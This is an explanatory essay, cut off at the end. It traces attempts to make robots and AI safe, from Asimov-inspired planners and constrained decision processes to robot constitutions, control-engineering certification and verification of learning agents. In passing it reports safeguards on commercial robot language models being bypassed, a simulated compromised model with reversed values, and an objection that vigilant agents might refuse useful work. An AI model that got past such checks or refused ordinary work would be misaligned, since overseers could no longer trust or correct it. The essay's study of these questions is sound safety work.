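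The planner first finds a plan that obeys the dont-disturb constraints and then adds steps for clearing up. It checks these steps too, since wiping crumbs off a counter may put them on the floor. If it cannot find a way to clear something up, it skips that item. Sometimes it does so unnecessarily, because two actions would have achieved the goal and it had already chosen the one that leaves a permanent mess. Weld and Etzioni had not run into this problem in the cases they studied, because, they explain, most actions in software and in kitchens are easy to reverse. A household robot would need a dont-disturb constraint for glasses, since breaking one can't easily be reversed.

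They also considered a constraint for things that a task must use up, such as the eggs in an omelette. But to use as few eggs as possible, the agent might again have to compare every plan.

### The planner's three assumptions

The guarantee depends on three assumptions that Weld and Etzioni state: the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, nothing but the agent changes the world, and every action has exactly the effects listed for it. These simplifications are tolerable for a disk with a single user, but none of them holds in a family's dining room.

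The robot that clears the table could still put a lit candle on the windowsill, under a curtain, even if its maker had given it the constraint that the curtain is not on fire. Its list of effects for moving the candle contains two items: the candle is on the windowsill, and it is no longer on the table. Neither mentions the curtain, so the planner finds no threat to the constraint and accepts the move. To prevent the fire, somebody would have to add to the list that a lit candle ignites whatever hangs above it. They would have to do the same for every other hazard in the house, because the planner cannot work out effects missing from its lists.

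The initial state is just as much of a problem, because the robot has to locate people with its sensors. According to CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*, a post by a specialist in rescue robots, a researcher once told the press that a robot obeyed the First Law because it avoided people, when it was only avoiding heat sources. A robot like this would also avoid a radiator, and might miss someone in a thick coat.

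Other people also change things while the robot works. A plan for carrying the carving knife may be harmless when the robot makes it but dangerous two seconds later, when the two-year-old runs across the room. The definition also fails on a disk if a second user saves a new document after the agent has started. The document is not on tape, but the constraint does not stop the agent from deleting it because the document did not exist at the start.

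The designer has no good way to represent unpredictable effects. Suppose the gripper drops one glass in a thousand. If the list of effects for lifting a glass includes breakage, every lift threatens the constraint against breaking glasses, and the planner must reject them all. If the list omits breakage, its plans don't account for a real risk. In both cases, the robot cannot treat a small risk as tolerable. Weld and Etzioni said the most important assumptions to weaken were those of an unchanging world and complete information.

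### Harm by inaction

So far the constraints cover only the robot's own actions, which are the subject of the first half of Asimov's First Law. Weld and Etzioni call an agent "vigilant" if it also prevents a person from harming herself. Computers already had a primitive form of vigilance in the prompt that requires a user to confirm that she wants to delete all her files. To go further, Weld and Etzioni suggest that each constraint could also specify whose actions it covers, whether the agent's own, a particular person's, or everyone's.

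They raise several objections to their own suggestion. The agent doesn't know what other people are trying to do, so it might clear away the ingredients while somebody is still cooking. Users would probably find vigilance extremely annoying. In a complex world that it only partly knows, a vigilant agent might also turn down useful work to spend all its time looking for dangers.

Vigilance also removes the guarantee that constraints never contradict one another, a difficulty they do not mention. Suppose one child is about to grab the carving knife while another, at the far end of the room, is about to pull a pan off the stove. If the constraints require the robot to keep both children unhurt whoever causes the harm, and it has time to reach only one of them, no plan satisfies both. Doing nothing no longer helps, because inaction can now break the rule. This is the deadlock within the First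 Law that Clarke found in Asimov's stories. The original dont-disturb constraints avoid it only because they leave out the half of the law that forbids allowing harm through inaction.

In *Implementing Asimov's First Law of Robotics*, Alvarez, Berge and colleagues addressed the whole First Law, including the ban on allowing harm through inaction. They put an agent that obeys the law in a simulation with an accident-prone human to find out what difficulties would arise.

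### Rules for agents that deal in probabilities

David Pynadath and Milind Tambe answered the call to arms at a conference in 2001. *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) dropped the assumption that actions have predictable effects. It used a Markov decision process, a model that gives, for each state and action, the probability of every possible next state and a score for how good the result is. A standard algorithm then computes a policy, which assigns to each state the action with the highest expected score.

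An action can have a high expected score and still carry a risk that people would not accept. Suppose a robot can carry a glass past a child or wait for a parent, and waiting is worth 5 points. Carrying the glass succeeds 98% of the time, which earns 10 points. The other 2% of the time, the glass breaks beside the child and the robot loses 100 points. The expected score for carrying is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8, so the robot carries the glass. With a penalty of 300 points, the expected score would be only 3.8 and the robot would wait. The child's safety therefore depends on the penalty someone chose for breaking the glass.

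Pynadath and Tambe let people add explicit constraints, which the agent must obey regardless of the scores. A parent could forbid the robot to carry glass within a metre of a child, and the robot would then look for the best policy that obeys this rule. Some of the four types of constraint forbid behaviour, and others require it. Pynadath and Tambe proved that their algorithm enforces the constraints correctly, and reported results from a real-world deployment. Constraints that require behaviour can express some of what Asimov's clause on inaction was meant to achieve. But one person may require what another forbids, so a set of constraints is no longer guaranteed to be consistent. The proof does not show that the model's states and probabilities fit the real dining room. It also does not cover agents that go on learning, which Diana Gordon had studied in 2000.

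Their wider subject was when an agent should decide for itself and when it should leave a decision to a person. An agent that hands over a decision once and then waits may hold up everyone else if the person doesn't reply. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* therefore proposes that the agent plan a sequence of steps. A robot might ask the mother whether to move the candle, ask the father if she doesn't answer, and change its own schedule to give them more time. In *Asimovian Multiagents*, Schurr, Varakantham and colleagues later applied the laws to teams of people and agents.

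An agent that doesn't know what people count as harm can also ask them. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh consider an agent that cannot do its job without side effects that it doesn't know to be safe. Their algorithm asks the user about as few of these side effects as possible until it either finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. People then don't have to list every permission in advance, but the agent can ask only about side effects in its model, which did not include the burning curtain.

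### Rules in ordinary language

In 2009 roboticists said they could not build Asimov's laws into a robot because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" (quoted in Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, 2025). Large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, can take instructions in English. A designer can now put rules for a robot at the start of those instructions, and a list of such rules is called a robot constitution.

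Google DeepMind tried such a rule on a fleet of real robots. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) used robots with one arm on a wheeled base to collect training data in offices, kitchens and cafeterias, with one person supervising three to five of them. Over seven months in four buildings, the robots made about 77,000 attempts at tasks. Before each attempt, one model described what the robot's camera saw, and a language model suggested tasks. The language model then checked its own suggestions, and either chose a way to carry out each task or gave a reason to reject it.

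The constitution guides both the suggestions and the check. Some of its rules adapt Asimov's laws. Others require the robot to keep away from people, animals, sharp or fragile objects and electrical equipment. A third group covers the robot's limits. For example, it has only one arm, so it should not open a fridge and take out a drink at the same time.

Ahn and colleagues examined 259 tasks that the system had suggested in 64 scenes, and judged 31 unsuitable because they were unsafe or the robot could not do them. The check rejected 17 of the 31, or 55%. It also rejected 28 of the 228 suitable tasks. The 14 unsuitable tasks that passed had all been suggested for a human operator to perform by remote control, and the operators turned them down.

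In a harder test, the researchers set up five scenes with people, sharp objects or lifelike toy animals. Without the constitution, only 9 of 50 suggested tasks were suitable. With the constitution guiding the suggestions, 35 of 50 were. When it also guided the check, 30 tasks remained, of which 25 were suitable, so the check had removed ten of the 15 bad suggestions and ten good ones. The check did better when the researchers asked for unsafe tasks, rejecting 34 of 36. Obvious dangers may be easier for the model to detect than the mistakes it makes when instructed to follow the rules, although these samples are small.

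Ahn and colleagues warn that a language model may not follow its instructions, and that a few unsafe tasks will get past the check. They therefore kept human supervisors and added conventional safety controls that do not depend on the language model. People have already bypassed the safeguards of language models that control commercial robots.

### Testing a robot's judgement of harm

Sermanet and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, built the ASIMOV benchmark to test how well models judge harm. For one part, they started with photographs of ordinary homes and offices. A model suggested a way to make each scene hazardous, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator altered the picture. The model then wrote instructions for a robot in that scene, some harmless and some not. For another part, a model turned injury reports from about 100 American hospitals into questions,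 such as whether to stand on the very edge of a chair to reach a high shelf. Other questions pose dilemmas, many from science fiction. People judged 1,140 of the instructions, and a model's score is the share of its answers that match theirs.

The researchers also used models to write constitutions. A model wrote a rule for each hazardous scene, such as never to point a running chainsaw at a living being. A program then merged the rules, leaving out any that repeated or conflicted with earlier ones. A model could then generate a case in which a rule gives the wrong result and amend the rule by adding an exception. For example, Asimov's First Law might stop a robot surgeon from making the first cut, so the model amended it to allow for minimising harm.

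The researchers tested 339 constitutions on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, in two conditions. In the normal condition, the model answered the questions as usual. In the other, they simulated a compromised model whose sense of good and bad is reversed but which still has to follow its constitution. The second condition shows how much guidance the constitution provides without help from the model's own good sense.

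| Constitution | Normal | Reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's laws after ten rounds of amendment | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Two lines about a "good person", amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules after ten rounds of amendment | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Sermanet and colleagues report the 84.3% as their best result. It is almost 26 points higher than the 58.6% for no constitution, but most of that difference comes from the reversed condition. In normal use the gain is about four points, and part of it may come from the wording of the question. Without a constitution, the model was asked whether an instruction was undesirable, which is vaguer than asking whether it broke a rule. Even with the best constitution, the model's answers differed from people's on one instruction in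 eight.

Amending the rules also does not reliably raise scores. Five rounds of amendment raised the average for one set of 32 generated rules from 68.7% to 80.6%, but ten rounds lowered the average for Asimov's laws by more than seven points. On the questions about injuries, adding Asimov's laws slightly lowered the score of Gemini 1.5 Pro and slightly raised that of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. The effect of a constitution therefore depends on the model. These results date from March 2025, and newer models have since replaced both.

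In a further test, a second model checked seven dangerous commands that a compromised model had given to a self-driving robot. It caught all seven with some constitutions but only five with others. It also caught all seven with no constitution, when it was told to reason step by step and reminded that the situation was real. Seven commands are too few to establish much, because a checker that misses a third of dangerous commands would still catch all seven about once in 17 tries.

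### Rules that can be proved and rules that can be read

A constitution can cover hazards that nobody has listed. In one example from Sermanet and colleagues, a robot cook is told to leave the kitchen with the stove still on. Gemini rejected the instruction under a general rule about dealing with potential hazards, and suggested turning off the stove first. Weld and Etzioni's planner could have done this only if someone had written down in advance what an unattended stove can cause. The same flexibility produces strange mistakes. In a live demonstration, the model correctly objected to using a knife on a hand, but on another occasion it objected to cutting a banana, citing its fragility.

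A designer who writes the rules in English also gives up any guarantee that they are consistent. Merging removes some conflicts, but Sermanet and colleagues leave finding and resolving the rest to future work, and say that nobody should use their constitutions where a robot needs safety guarantees. With dont-disturb, consistency follows from the definition, and the planner's check is exact as long as the three assumptions hold.

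A constitution makes validation easier. A parent can read a list of rules in English, notice that it omits the grandmother's nut allergy, and add a line. Clarke had worried that a robot's values might be scattered through its software, where later generations could not easily change them, and a written constitution largely avoids this. But the benefit shrinks as the text gets longer. The constitution that scored 84.3% runs to about 298,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel, and few families would read it before using the robot. Sermanet and colleagues also found one of about 12,500 characters that averaged 82.3%.

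The two kinds of rule also differ in how mistakes are corrected. If a planner with dont-disturb constraints puts the candle under the curtain, an engineer can add the missing effect to its list. The planner will then reject that move whenever its information includes the curtain's position and the fact that the candle is lit. A parent can correct a constitution much more easily, by adding a sentence about candles. But she would have to test the robot to learn whether the new sentence works and whether it has changed the robot's judgement about anything else.

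## Whether AI could be trusted to control hazardous equipment

A rule against causing harm cannot prevent an accident if the program applying it decides too late. Control engineers design the systems that keep chemical plants and aircraft within safe limits, and those systems had always had to respond by a deadline. In the 1980s, control engineers began to ask whether AI could meet such deadlines.

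"AI" then chiefly meant expert systems, which store knowledge as if-then rules, such as "if the coolant flow is low and the pump is running, suspect a blocked pipe". A separate program, the inference engine, looks for rules whose conditions are true, applies one, adds the conclusion to the known facts and repeats the process. In *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, a report for NASA, Rushby (1988) uses temperature conversion to show how this differs from ordinary software. An ordinary program needs one instruction to convert Fahrenheit to Celsius and another for the reverse. A knowledge-based system, such as an expert system, can store the one formula that relates them, and its inference engine can apply it in either direction. Some engineers also tried small neural networks, which learn a response from examples instead of following written rules.

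### What engineers hoped to gain

M. G. Rodd, a control engineer at the University of Wales in Swansea, helped to bring AI and control engineering together. He co-edited *Artificial Intelligence in Real-Time Control* (Rodd and Suski, 1989), the proceedings of a 1988 workshop in Swansea. In *A survey of real-time AI systems*, Rodd and Verbruggen (1992) explained why AI attracted industry. Established methods could no longer extract the last few per cent of efficiency from a plant, and plants were becoming more complex. Expert systems were among the few products of AI research that seemed ready to help. Rodd and Verbruggen told engineers not to be intimidated by expert systems and to treat them as "just another way of programming our computers".

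James Taylor, a control engineer at General Electric, saw a more mundane benefit in writing control logic as rules, because the logic would be easier to read and change. Much control software handles startup, changes between operating conditions, and the detection and handling of failures. Engineers often improvised this logic, so it was hard to understand or extend. But Taylor also complained, in *The Use of Expert Systems for Control System Design and Real-Time Control*, that colleagues expected magic, underestimated the skill of a human operator doing a seemingly routine job, and planned systems that no realistic computer could run fast enough. He called this last habit the "Cray-in-the-sky" syndrome, after the supercomputers of the time.

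NASA was interested in programs that would diagnose aircraft faults and advise pilots on fuel and thrust, though no cockpit yet had such an aid when Rushby wrote. In hospitals, the hope was to reduce errors by tired or overloaded staff. Fox reported that others feared catastrophes, including ones whose causes nobody could establish. He also cited a 1989 British report, from a group chaired by Margaret Boden, in connection with calls to restrict unsupervised systems where safety was at stake.

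Keeping a person in charge may not remove the problem. Rushby repeats folklore that users either ignore programs that only give advice or rely on them completely. If a pilot always follows such a program's advice, the program is in effect controlling the aircraft.

### The case against certification

Rodd put the question in the title of a paper, "Safe AI – is this possible?". Rueß and Burton (2022), whose own *Safe AI* echoes that title, date it to December 1994, and a journal version followed in 1995. Rodd's work with colleagues in the same years shows why a control engineer would ask. Much of it concerns "hard real-time" control, in which a late answer counts as a failure even if it is correct. Together with what other engineers wrote about specifications, it supports the following argument:

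1. Controlling hazardous equipment requires a correct response before a deadline.
2. An expert system that searches through rules has no guaranteed response time.
3. Nobody can write a complete specification of what an expert system or a trained neural network should do.
4. A certifier should approve a control system only if somebody has shown that it meets its specification and its deadlines.

If all four premises are true, nobody should certify an expert system or a neural network to control hazardous equipment. But the premises about response times and specifications describe how engineers built AI systems at the time, and engineers could try to build them differently.

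### When the right answer comes too late

A hypothetical chemical reactor illustrates the problem of timing. An alarm sounds at 180 °C, the temperature is rising by 2 °C per second, and the reaction runs out of control at 190 °C, which leaves five seconds. The cooling valve takes two seconds to open, so the expert system has three seconds to diagnose the fault and send the order.

Suppose the diagnosis has six stages, with four possible explanations at each, and the program goes back and tries another whenever one fails. There are 4⁶ = 4,096 complete lines of reasoning. If each takes 2 milliseconds and the right one is usually among the first 50, the program normally answers within 0.1 seconds. But with an unusual combination of faults, the right line might come last, and the program would take about 8.2 seconds. An engineer who tested the program on a few hundred ordinary faults would probably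 never see this delay.

A computer ten times faster would reduce the worst case to about 0.8 seconds, well inside the deadline. If new rules then created a seventh stage, the worst case would rise to about 3.3 seconds and the system could miss the deadline again. Some sets of rules have no worst case, because their conclusions can keep triggering further rules forever.

*An Approach to the Design of Expert Systems for Hard Real-Time Control* (Jones and Rodd, 1994) concluded that existing expert-system tools for real-time use did not fully provide the reliability and guaranteed response that control requires. The paper proposed a compiler that translates a system's rules, including rules about time and uncertainty, before the system goes into service. The result is an ordinary procedure with a guaranteed worst-case running time. If the longest route through such a procedure for the reactor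 contains 900 tests, each taking at most 1 millisecond, the answer arrives within 0.9 seconds, whatever combination of faults occurs.

The compiler therefore answers the premise about response times for any rules it can translate. It doesn't check that the rules are right, so a compiled system with a faulty rule can respond on time and still open the wrong valve. Jones and Rodd's design also allows redundant software, so that the system keeps running if one program fails, but programs that share a faulty rule will make the same mistake.

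*Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications*, an essay by Harper from 2000, describes a related problem with robots of the 1960s and 1970s. These robots built a symbolic model of their surroundings, planned a series of actions and then carried them out. They could stack blocks in a plain room, but outdoors some stood still because the model kept changing and they had to keep replanning, while others acted on an outdated model and ran into things. Long shadows were particularly troublesome because they changed the apparent shape of objects.

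Harper recommends an alternative from the 1980s, in which many simple modules run at the same time and each links sensor readings directly to actions for one task. One robot built this way collected empty drink cans in an ordinary office and avoided people who walked in and out. Such a robot can respond quickly because it doesn't stop to plan, which makes deadlines easier to meet. But nobody writes down its overall behaviour, which emerges from the modules and their surroundings, so a complete specification is harder to write.

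Faster processing also can't correct a misread image. Harper quotes the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who rode in a self-driving car at a demonstration of an American automated highway. On a straight stretch, the car suddenly turned left and the safety driver had to grab the wheel. He explained that a shadow about four inches wide had confused the vision system. Harper wonders whether the computer was too slow to update its model of the road, but if the system misidentified the shadow, a faster computer would have made the same mistake sooner.

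### Specifying how badly a system may perform

Specifications were a harder problem than deadlines. Developers typically built an expert system by interviewing specialists, writing rules, trying them out, and adding a rule whenever they found a case the others didn't cover. Rushby quotes the software engineer David Parnas, who observed that rules obtained by studying people are inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate. Often several rules apply at once, and the inference engine must choose between them. A small change in the input can alter this choice, so the system may give very different answers in two nearly identical situations. Engineers therefore can't safely assume that a system that handles one case well will do the same for a similar one.

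Without a specification, people may not notice a failure. Almost any diagnosis the system gives can look reasonable at first, and people may discover a mistake only when they take an engine apart or perform an autopsy.

Rushby proposed dividing the requirements into two kinds. Service requirements cover matters such as input format and processing speed, which engineers can state as exactly as for any other software. Competency requirements cover the part that calls for expertise, and he divided these into the desired level of performance and the lowest acceptable level. Engineers may have to leave the desired level vague ("as well as the factory's experts"), but they can sometimes state the minimum exactly, and the minimum matters most for safety.

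His example is a program that planned how to load army equipment onto transport aircraft. The best plan is hard to define, and it is even harder to tell whether a given plan is the best. But if soldiers are to drop the equipment by parachute, the aircraft must stay balanced at every stage of the unloading. Another program can check this by calculating the centre of gravity.

As an example of such a check, suppose three 10-tonne vehicles stand 4, 8 and 12 metres from the front of the hold, and the cargo's centre of gravity must stay between 5.5 and 9 metres.

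| Stage | Positions of the vehicles | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Before unloading | 4, 8 and 12 m | 8.0 m |
| Rear vehicle at the door | 4, 8 and 16 m | 9.3 m |
| Rear vehicle dropped | 4 and 8 m | 6.0 m |

The cargo is within the limits before and after the drop, but not while the rear vehicle is at the door, so the checker rejects the plan. This check doesn't depend on how the planner arrived at the plan, so for this one requirement people need to trust only the checker and the figures for weight and position, not the planner.

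This weakens the premise about specifications, because a certifier may need an exact statement of only the minimum, not of everything the system should do. The method works best when there is time to reject an answer. The loading crew can ask for another plan, but if a checker rejects the reactor program's order with one second left, something else has to cool the reactor. The method also works only where somebody can state the minimum, and for a medical diagnosis, "not dangerously wrong" may be as hard to define as "right".

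Rushby and Whitehurst (1989) followed this up with two ways of writing exact specifications for different classes of expert system. One treats the task as satisfying a set of constraints, such as those on a loading plan. The other treats it as running a model backwards. For example, a model of an electrical circuit can predict the symptoms of a given fault, and a diagnostic system has to work back from the symptoms to the fault. An engineer can also use such a model to test the expert system easily, by inserting faults into the model, passing the resulting symptoms to the expert system and checking whether it finds the faults.

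This approach was hard to apply to neural networks. In *Safety critical neural networks*, Morgan and Austin (1995) noted that engineers had no unambiguous way to specify a network. Even with one, they thought, it would be difficult to prove that a network met its specification, although networks are simpler than most software. Developers tended to use networks for problems without a well-defined solution, and could not easily divide a network into useful parts and analyse each separately. They expected existing verification methods to fail and suggested more complete testing instead.

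Neural networks have become harder to understand as they have grown. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that traditional assurance requires a near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, and that this is considered infeasible for AI and machine learning. Checking a plan for balance avoids this problem because people only have to understand the checker.

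### What the tests of the time had shown

If developers couldn't prove that an expert system was safe, they could compare it with people. MYCIN was a program that advised doctors on treating infections. Its developers mixed its recommendations with those of nine people, from students to members of the medical faculty, and gave them to a panel of experts who didn't know the source of each one. The experts judged 65% of MYCIN's recommendations correct, compared with at most 62.5% for any of the nine people.

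Rushby describes this test as a sound way to avoid prejudice against computers, but notes that it used only ten cases. A test of that size can show that a system can perform at an expert level, but it reveals little about how often the system goes badly wrong, which a certifier of hazardous equipment needs to know.

R1, a program that worked out how to assemble the parts of a large computer, shows how such tests can mislead. Its developers planned to try it on batches of 50 orders, but cut each batch to the ten most recent, many of them trivial. After five batches, they judged R1 expert enough for routine use. A year later, a human expert was still reviewing its work and changing 40% to 50% of its configurations. Some of these changes may have been matters of taste, since the experts who had evaluated R1 disagreed about the right way to do the job.

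Rushby also questioned whether an expert system was always needed. In one study, experts predicted the grades of students at the University of Oregon with an average validity of 0.37, where 1 would be perfect. A formula that gave each piece of information equal weight scored 0.60. Such a formula takes the same short time for every case, and anybody can read it. But it works well only if each piece of information points toward the same prediction regardless of the rest, and in a reactor, the meaning of high pressure may depend on whether a valve is open.

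Other engineers blamed the careless way people had built these systems. Rushby quotes two of them on a vicious circle in which nobody demanded verification of expert systems because nobody knew how to do it, and nobody knew how because nobody demanded it. French, Culbert and Hamilton, in *Experiences in Improving the State of the Practice in Verification and Validation*, argued that the reliability of a knowledge-based system, like that of any software, depends on disciplined programming and testing throughout its development. R1's history supports them, since harder test cases would have shown its weaknesses earlier. But discipline can only expose failures that somebody recognises as such, so it requires at least a minimum specification.

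### A reasonable decision that ends in an accident

Even a correct and timely decision may not prevent harm. Harper gives the example of an Airbus A320 that ran off the end of the runway after landing at Warsaw in severe weather on 14 September 1993. In his account, which he put together from web pages and his memory of news reports, air traffic control had misinformed the pilots about the wind, and the aircraft came in too fast and banked to one side. The braking system was designed to wait until the aircraft's weight had settled evenly on the wheels, which was delayed because the wings were still producing lift. By the time the wheel brakes and spoilers (wing panels that help slow the aircraft) activated, too little runway was left.

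Harper thinks the system made the right decision. Braking with unevenly loaded wheels can make an aircraft swerve off the side of the runway, which at high speed is just as dangerous, and the pilots might still have wanted to take off again. He concludes that a machine's surroundings can force it into danger even when it acts reasonably, and that this limits how safe any autonomous system can be. Suppose that, over the life of a fleet, bad weather and wrong information would cause 10 accidents and software errors would cause one. Perfect software would reduce the total only from 11 to 10.

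The general point is sound, but Warsaw is not a clear example of it. The system used the weight on the wheels as evidence that the aircraft had landed, and someone had decided how much weight was enough. A lower threshold might have started the brakes earlier at Warsaw but caused more swerving on other landings. Judging whether the actual threshold was a mistake requires knowing how often each kind of landing occurs, and Harper gives no figures. The share of accidents caused by the surroundings is also not fixed, since software that compared the aircraft's airspeed with its ground speed might have warned the pilots about the wind.

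The braking system was ordinary control software that few people would call AI. Harper chose it because its decision depended on what was happening outside the aircraft. He argues that aviation's failure-rate targets for on-board systems are based on pilots making such decisions. When a machine makes them instead, accidents that investigators used to attribute to human error become failures of the machine.

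### What certifiers could accept

Harper wrote his essay after an argument on a mailing list for safety engineers. One of them had said that the thought of applying formal proofs to intelligent systems "leaves me cold". Others advised developers to redesign their systems without AI. If the customer refused, developers should isolate the AI behind conventional components that could block dangerous actions, and if that was impossible, they should withdraw from the project. Harper endorsed this advice for anyone building a system at that time.

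For the longer term, Harper disputed the standard of proof. A proof that a program matches its specification is permanent, but a theory of how a machine will behave in the world can always be refuted by later evidence. Engineers accept this in other fields. They base airliner flight controls on Newton's mechanics, although physicists have a more complete theory. Harper thought certifiers should likewise accept a theory of intelligent behaviour that had withstood enough tests. This relaxes the premise about certification, but Newton's mechanics has an exact and well-tested range of use, and in 2000 engineers had no comparable theory for predicting what an intelligent machine would do.

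The main international standard of the period, IEC 61508, was cautious about AI. Its first parts appeared in 1998, and it covers electronic and programmable systems that perform safety functions. It has four "safety integrity levels", of which level 4 is the most demanding, and its part on software recommends or discourages particular techniques at each level. AI appears there only as a technique for correcting faults while a system is running. The standard makes no recommendation for or against this use at level 1, and marks it "not recommended" at levels 2, 3 and 4.

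A developer could still use the technique, but had to justify the choice and agree it with the assessor. The entry covered only fault correction, so it didn't settle whether an expert system could run a reactor in normal operation. Such a system would have had to meet the standard's general requirements for software. The hardest of these for expert systems to meet were the requirements for a specification and for evidence that the program met it.

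Nordland's conference paper *Can Artificial Intelligence Be Safe?* (2004), which cites IEC 61508 and the corresponding standard for railway software, drew attention to systems that use feedback on their past behaviour to change how they react to the same input. Such a system can seem to learn from its mistakes. This complicates certification because the system may react differently after further feedback than it did when it was tested. Rueß and Burton likewise describe traditional safety engineering as suited to machines that don't evolve and that work in well-defined surroundings.

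### Fox's method and the limits of guarantees

John Fox, the British medical AI researcher who had reported the fears of 1990, spent the following decade trying to build AI that could meet strict standards. In the early 1990s he set up the Rigorously Engineered Decisions (RED) project to develop a general design for programs that make decisions and carry out plans, and that people could trust at least as much as a competent person doing comparable work. This standard is closer to tolerable risk than to a requirement that the machine never be wrong.

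*Safe and sound* (Fox and Das, 2000) draws on this work and combines conventional software engineering with a systematic method of building intelligent agents for medicine. Its main principle is that designers should apply as much human and artificial intelligence to guaranteeing safety as to doing the job well. A program that recommends a drug, for instance, should also reason about what might go wrong if the patient takes it. Fox had argued in 1990 that such a program must be able to recognise that a decision is needed, revise its options when new information arrives, and show its goals and assumptions to a supervisor who can overrule it. These abilities help in situations that designers have not listed, but each adds software that can fail.

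Fox's clinical systems worked, but his safety methods didn't spread. In Muehlhauser's 2014 interview *John Fox on AI safety*, Fox said he had been naive to expect AI companies to accept a duty of care like that of drug companies. He found that they concentrated on winning and keeping customers. Safety testing is expensive, and it may also reveal that a product doesn't work as well as its maker claims. Fox also thought that software developers were overconfident, and assumed either that the worst wouldn't happen or that somebody else would deal with it. He expected AI to need regulation, as medicines do. His explanation rests on his own experience, but it would explain why safety methods were neglected even where they worked.

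Asked whether people could make a machine with general intelligence safe, Fox replied that guarantees might be impossible in principle, because existing methods reduce errors in situations that designers can anticipate, while people would expect a general system to deal with hazards its designers had not foreseen. He added that nobody had yet made clear what "safe" means in computational terms. Like Summerfield's argument about specifications, Fox's reason rules out a guarantee against every kind of harm but leaves open a guarantee about a hazard that somebody has listed, such as an unbalanced aircraft.

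Fox was much more confident about simple household and hospital robots. He thought they could do so few things that ordinary hazard analysis would probably be enough, with formal specification and model checking for intolerable failures. This was reasonable for the robots he had in mind, but his confidence doesn't carry over to a robot that clears a family's table using a vision-language-action model, because its range of behaviour is far wider.

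## Whether a proof of safety survives learning

A proof that a robot obeys a rule applies to the robot's program at the time of the proof. If the robot then learns, its program changes and the proof may no longer apply. Engineers could forbid learning once the robot is in use, but nobody can foresee everything it will meet in a home or on another planet. In the late 1990s Diana Gordon, a computer scientist at the US Naval Research Laboratory, began to study which changes leave a proof intact and how quickly a machine can recheck the program after other changes. Later, publishing as Diana Spears, she returned to the subject in *Assuring the Behavior of Adaptive Agents* (Spears, 2006).

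In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, Gordon (2000) answered Weld and Etzioni's call to arms, focusing on agents that learn. To show how much damage a well-meant change can do, she describes a 1991 breakdown in New York. In her account, the telephone company AT&T tried to relieve an electricity shortage by connecting its own generators to the local grid. The resulting overload cut off AT&T's power, and the failure spread to telephone networks and air traffic control across the country. People made that change, but Gordon expected software agents to make similar ones in future.

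### The lander and its two rovers

Gordon's main example is a lander on another planet with two rovers. The far rover collects samples and hands them to an intermediary rover, which takes them to the lander. The lander receives samples, transmits data to Earth or pauses.

Each machine has a plan in the form of a finite-state automaton, which is a finite set of states with rules for moving between them. The rules specify which actions the machine may take in each state, and which state comes next. The next state can also depend on what the other machines do. The lander's plan is small enough to write out in full:

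| Lander's state | Lander's action | Next state if the intermediary receives | Next state if the intermediary delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmitting | Transmit | Receiving | Transmitting |
| Transmitting | Pause | Pausing | Transmitting |
| Receiving | Receive | Transmitting | Receiving |
| Pausing | Pause | Receiving | Transmitting |

To check how the machines behave together, Gordon combines their plans into a "product", whose states are all the combinations of the individual states. The rovers have two states each and the lander has three, so the product has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 joint states. At each step, all three machines act at once. Suppose the far rover is collecting, the intermediary is receiving and the lander is transmitting. If the far rover delivers while the intermediary receives and the lander transmits, both rovers move to their delivering states and the lander moves to its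 receiving state.

Gordon wants this joint plan to satisfy a safety property and a liveness property:

- The intermediary never delivers while the lander transmits, because new data could then arrive while the lander is still sending old data.
- Whenever the far rover delivers, the lander eventually receives.

A model checker tests the ban by visiting every joint state the machines can reach and looking for the forbidden pair of actions. It tests the promise that the lander will receive by looking for a loop that the machines could follow forever after a delivery without the lander receiving anything. This is enough because an endless run through a finite number of states must eventually repeat a state. Gordon's model checker found that the joint plan satisfies both properties. She points out that few readers could have established this by looking at the plans, even though the plans are small.

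Whenever a machine adapts its plan while at work, for example because a part has broken, the most powerful computer in the group rechecks the joint plan. If the check fails, the machine tries a different change or repairs the plan. Gordon left methods of repair to later work and concentrated on the speed of rechecking, because the number of joint states multiplies with each added machine. Three machines with 45 states each have 91,125 joint states, and ten have about 3.4 × 10¹⁶.

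### Changes that need no new check

If the lander's transmitter breaks and the lander deletes "transmit" from its plan, nobody needs to recheck the plan. Gordon proved this for any deletion and any property. A plan satisfies a property if every run it allows does, and deleting an action or a transition can remove runs but cannot add any. The model checker had therefore already found that every remaining run satisfied the property. This is true even if the deleted transition lay on the path from a delivery to the lander's receiving it, because the deletion removes the whole of every run that used the transition.

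The theorem has a weakness for liveness properties because Gordon counts only endless runs. If a deletion leaves a robot in a state with no permitted action, the run ends there and is not counted, so it cannot count as a violation. A household robot could close its gripper on a child's hand, have no action left, and still formally satisfy the requirement that it eventually let go. Gordon notes that a learning program must check that its new plan allows at least one run, but a plan can pass that check and still contain a dead end.

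If learning adds a transition, no property proved earlier is guaranteed to still hold, because the new transition can allow runs that nobody has checked. It might itself permit the forbidden action.

Gordon also studied a change called "stay", which redirects a transition so that the agent remains in its current state. Suppose the household robot can wait in "holding" and then moves to "releasing", where it opens its gripper. If learning redirects this transition back to "holding", the robot can't do anything new, so it still obeys every ban on an action. But it can now wait forever, so it may violate the requirement that it eventually let go.

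Even for bans, the guarantee for "stay" applies only when learning changes a single plan, either one robot's own plan or a joint plan that all the machines share. Suppose instead that the lander has its own plan and redirects its move from transmitting to receiving, so that it stays in the transmitting state. This change gives the lander no new action, but the joint step described above now ends with both rovers in their delivering states and the lander still in its transmitting state. From there the intermediary must deliver and the lander may transmit, so the next step can break the ban.

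### Half a billion times faster

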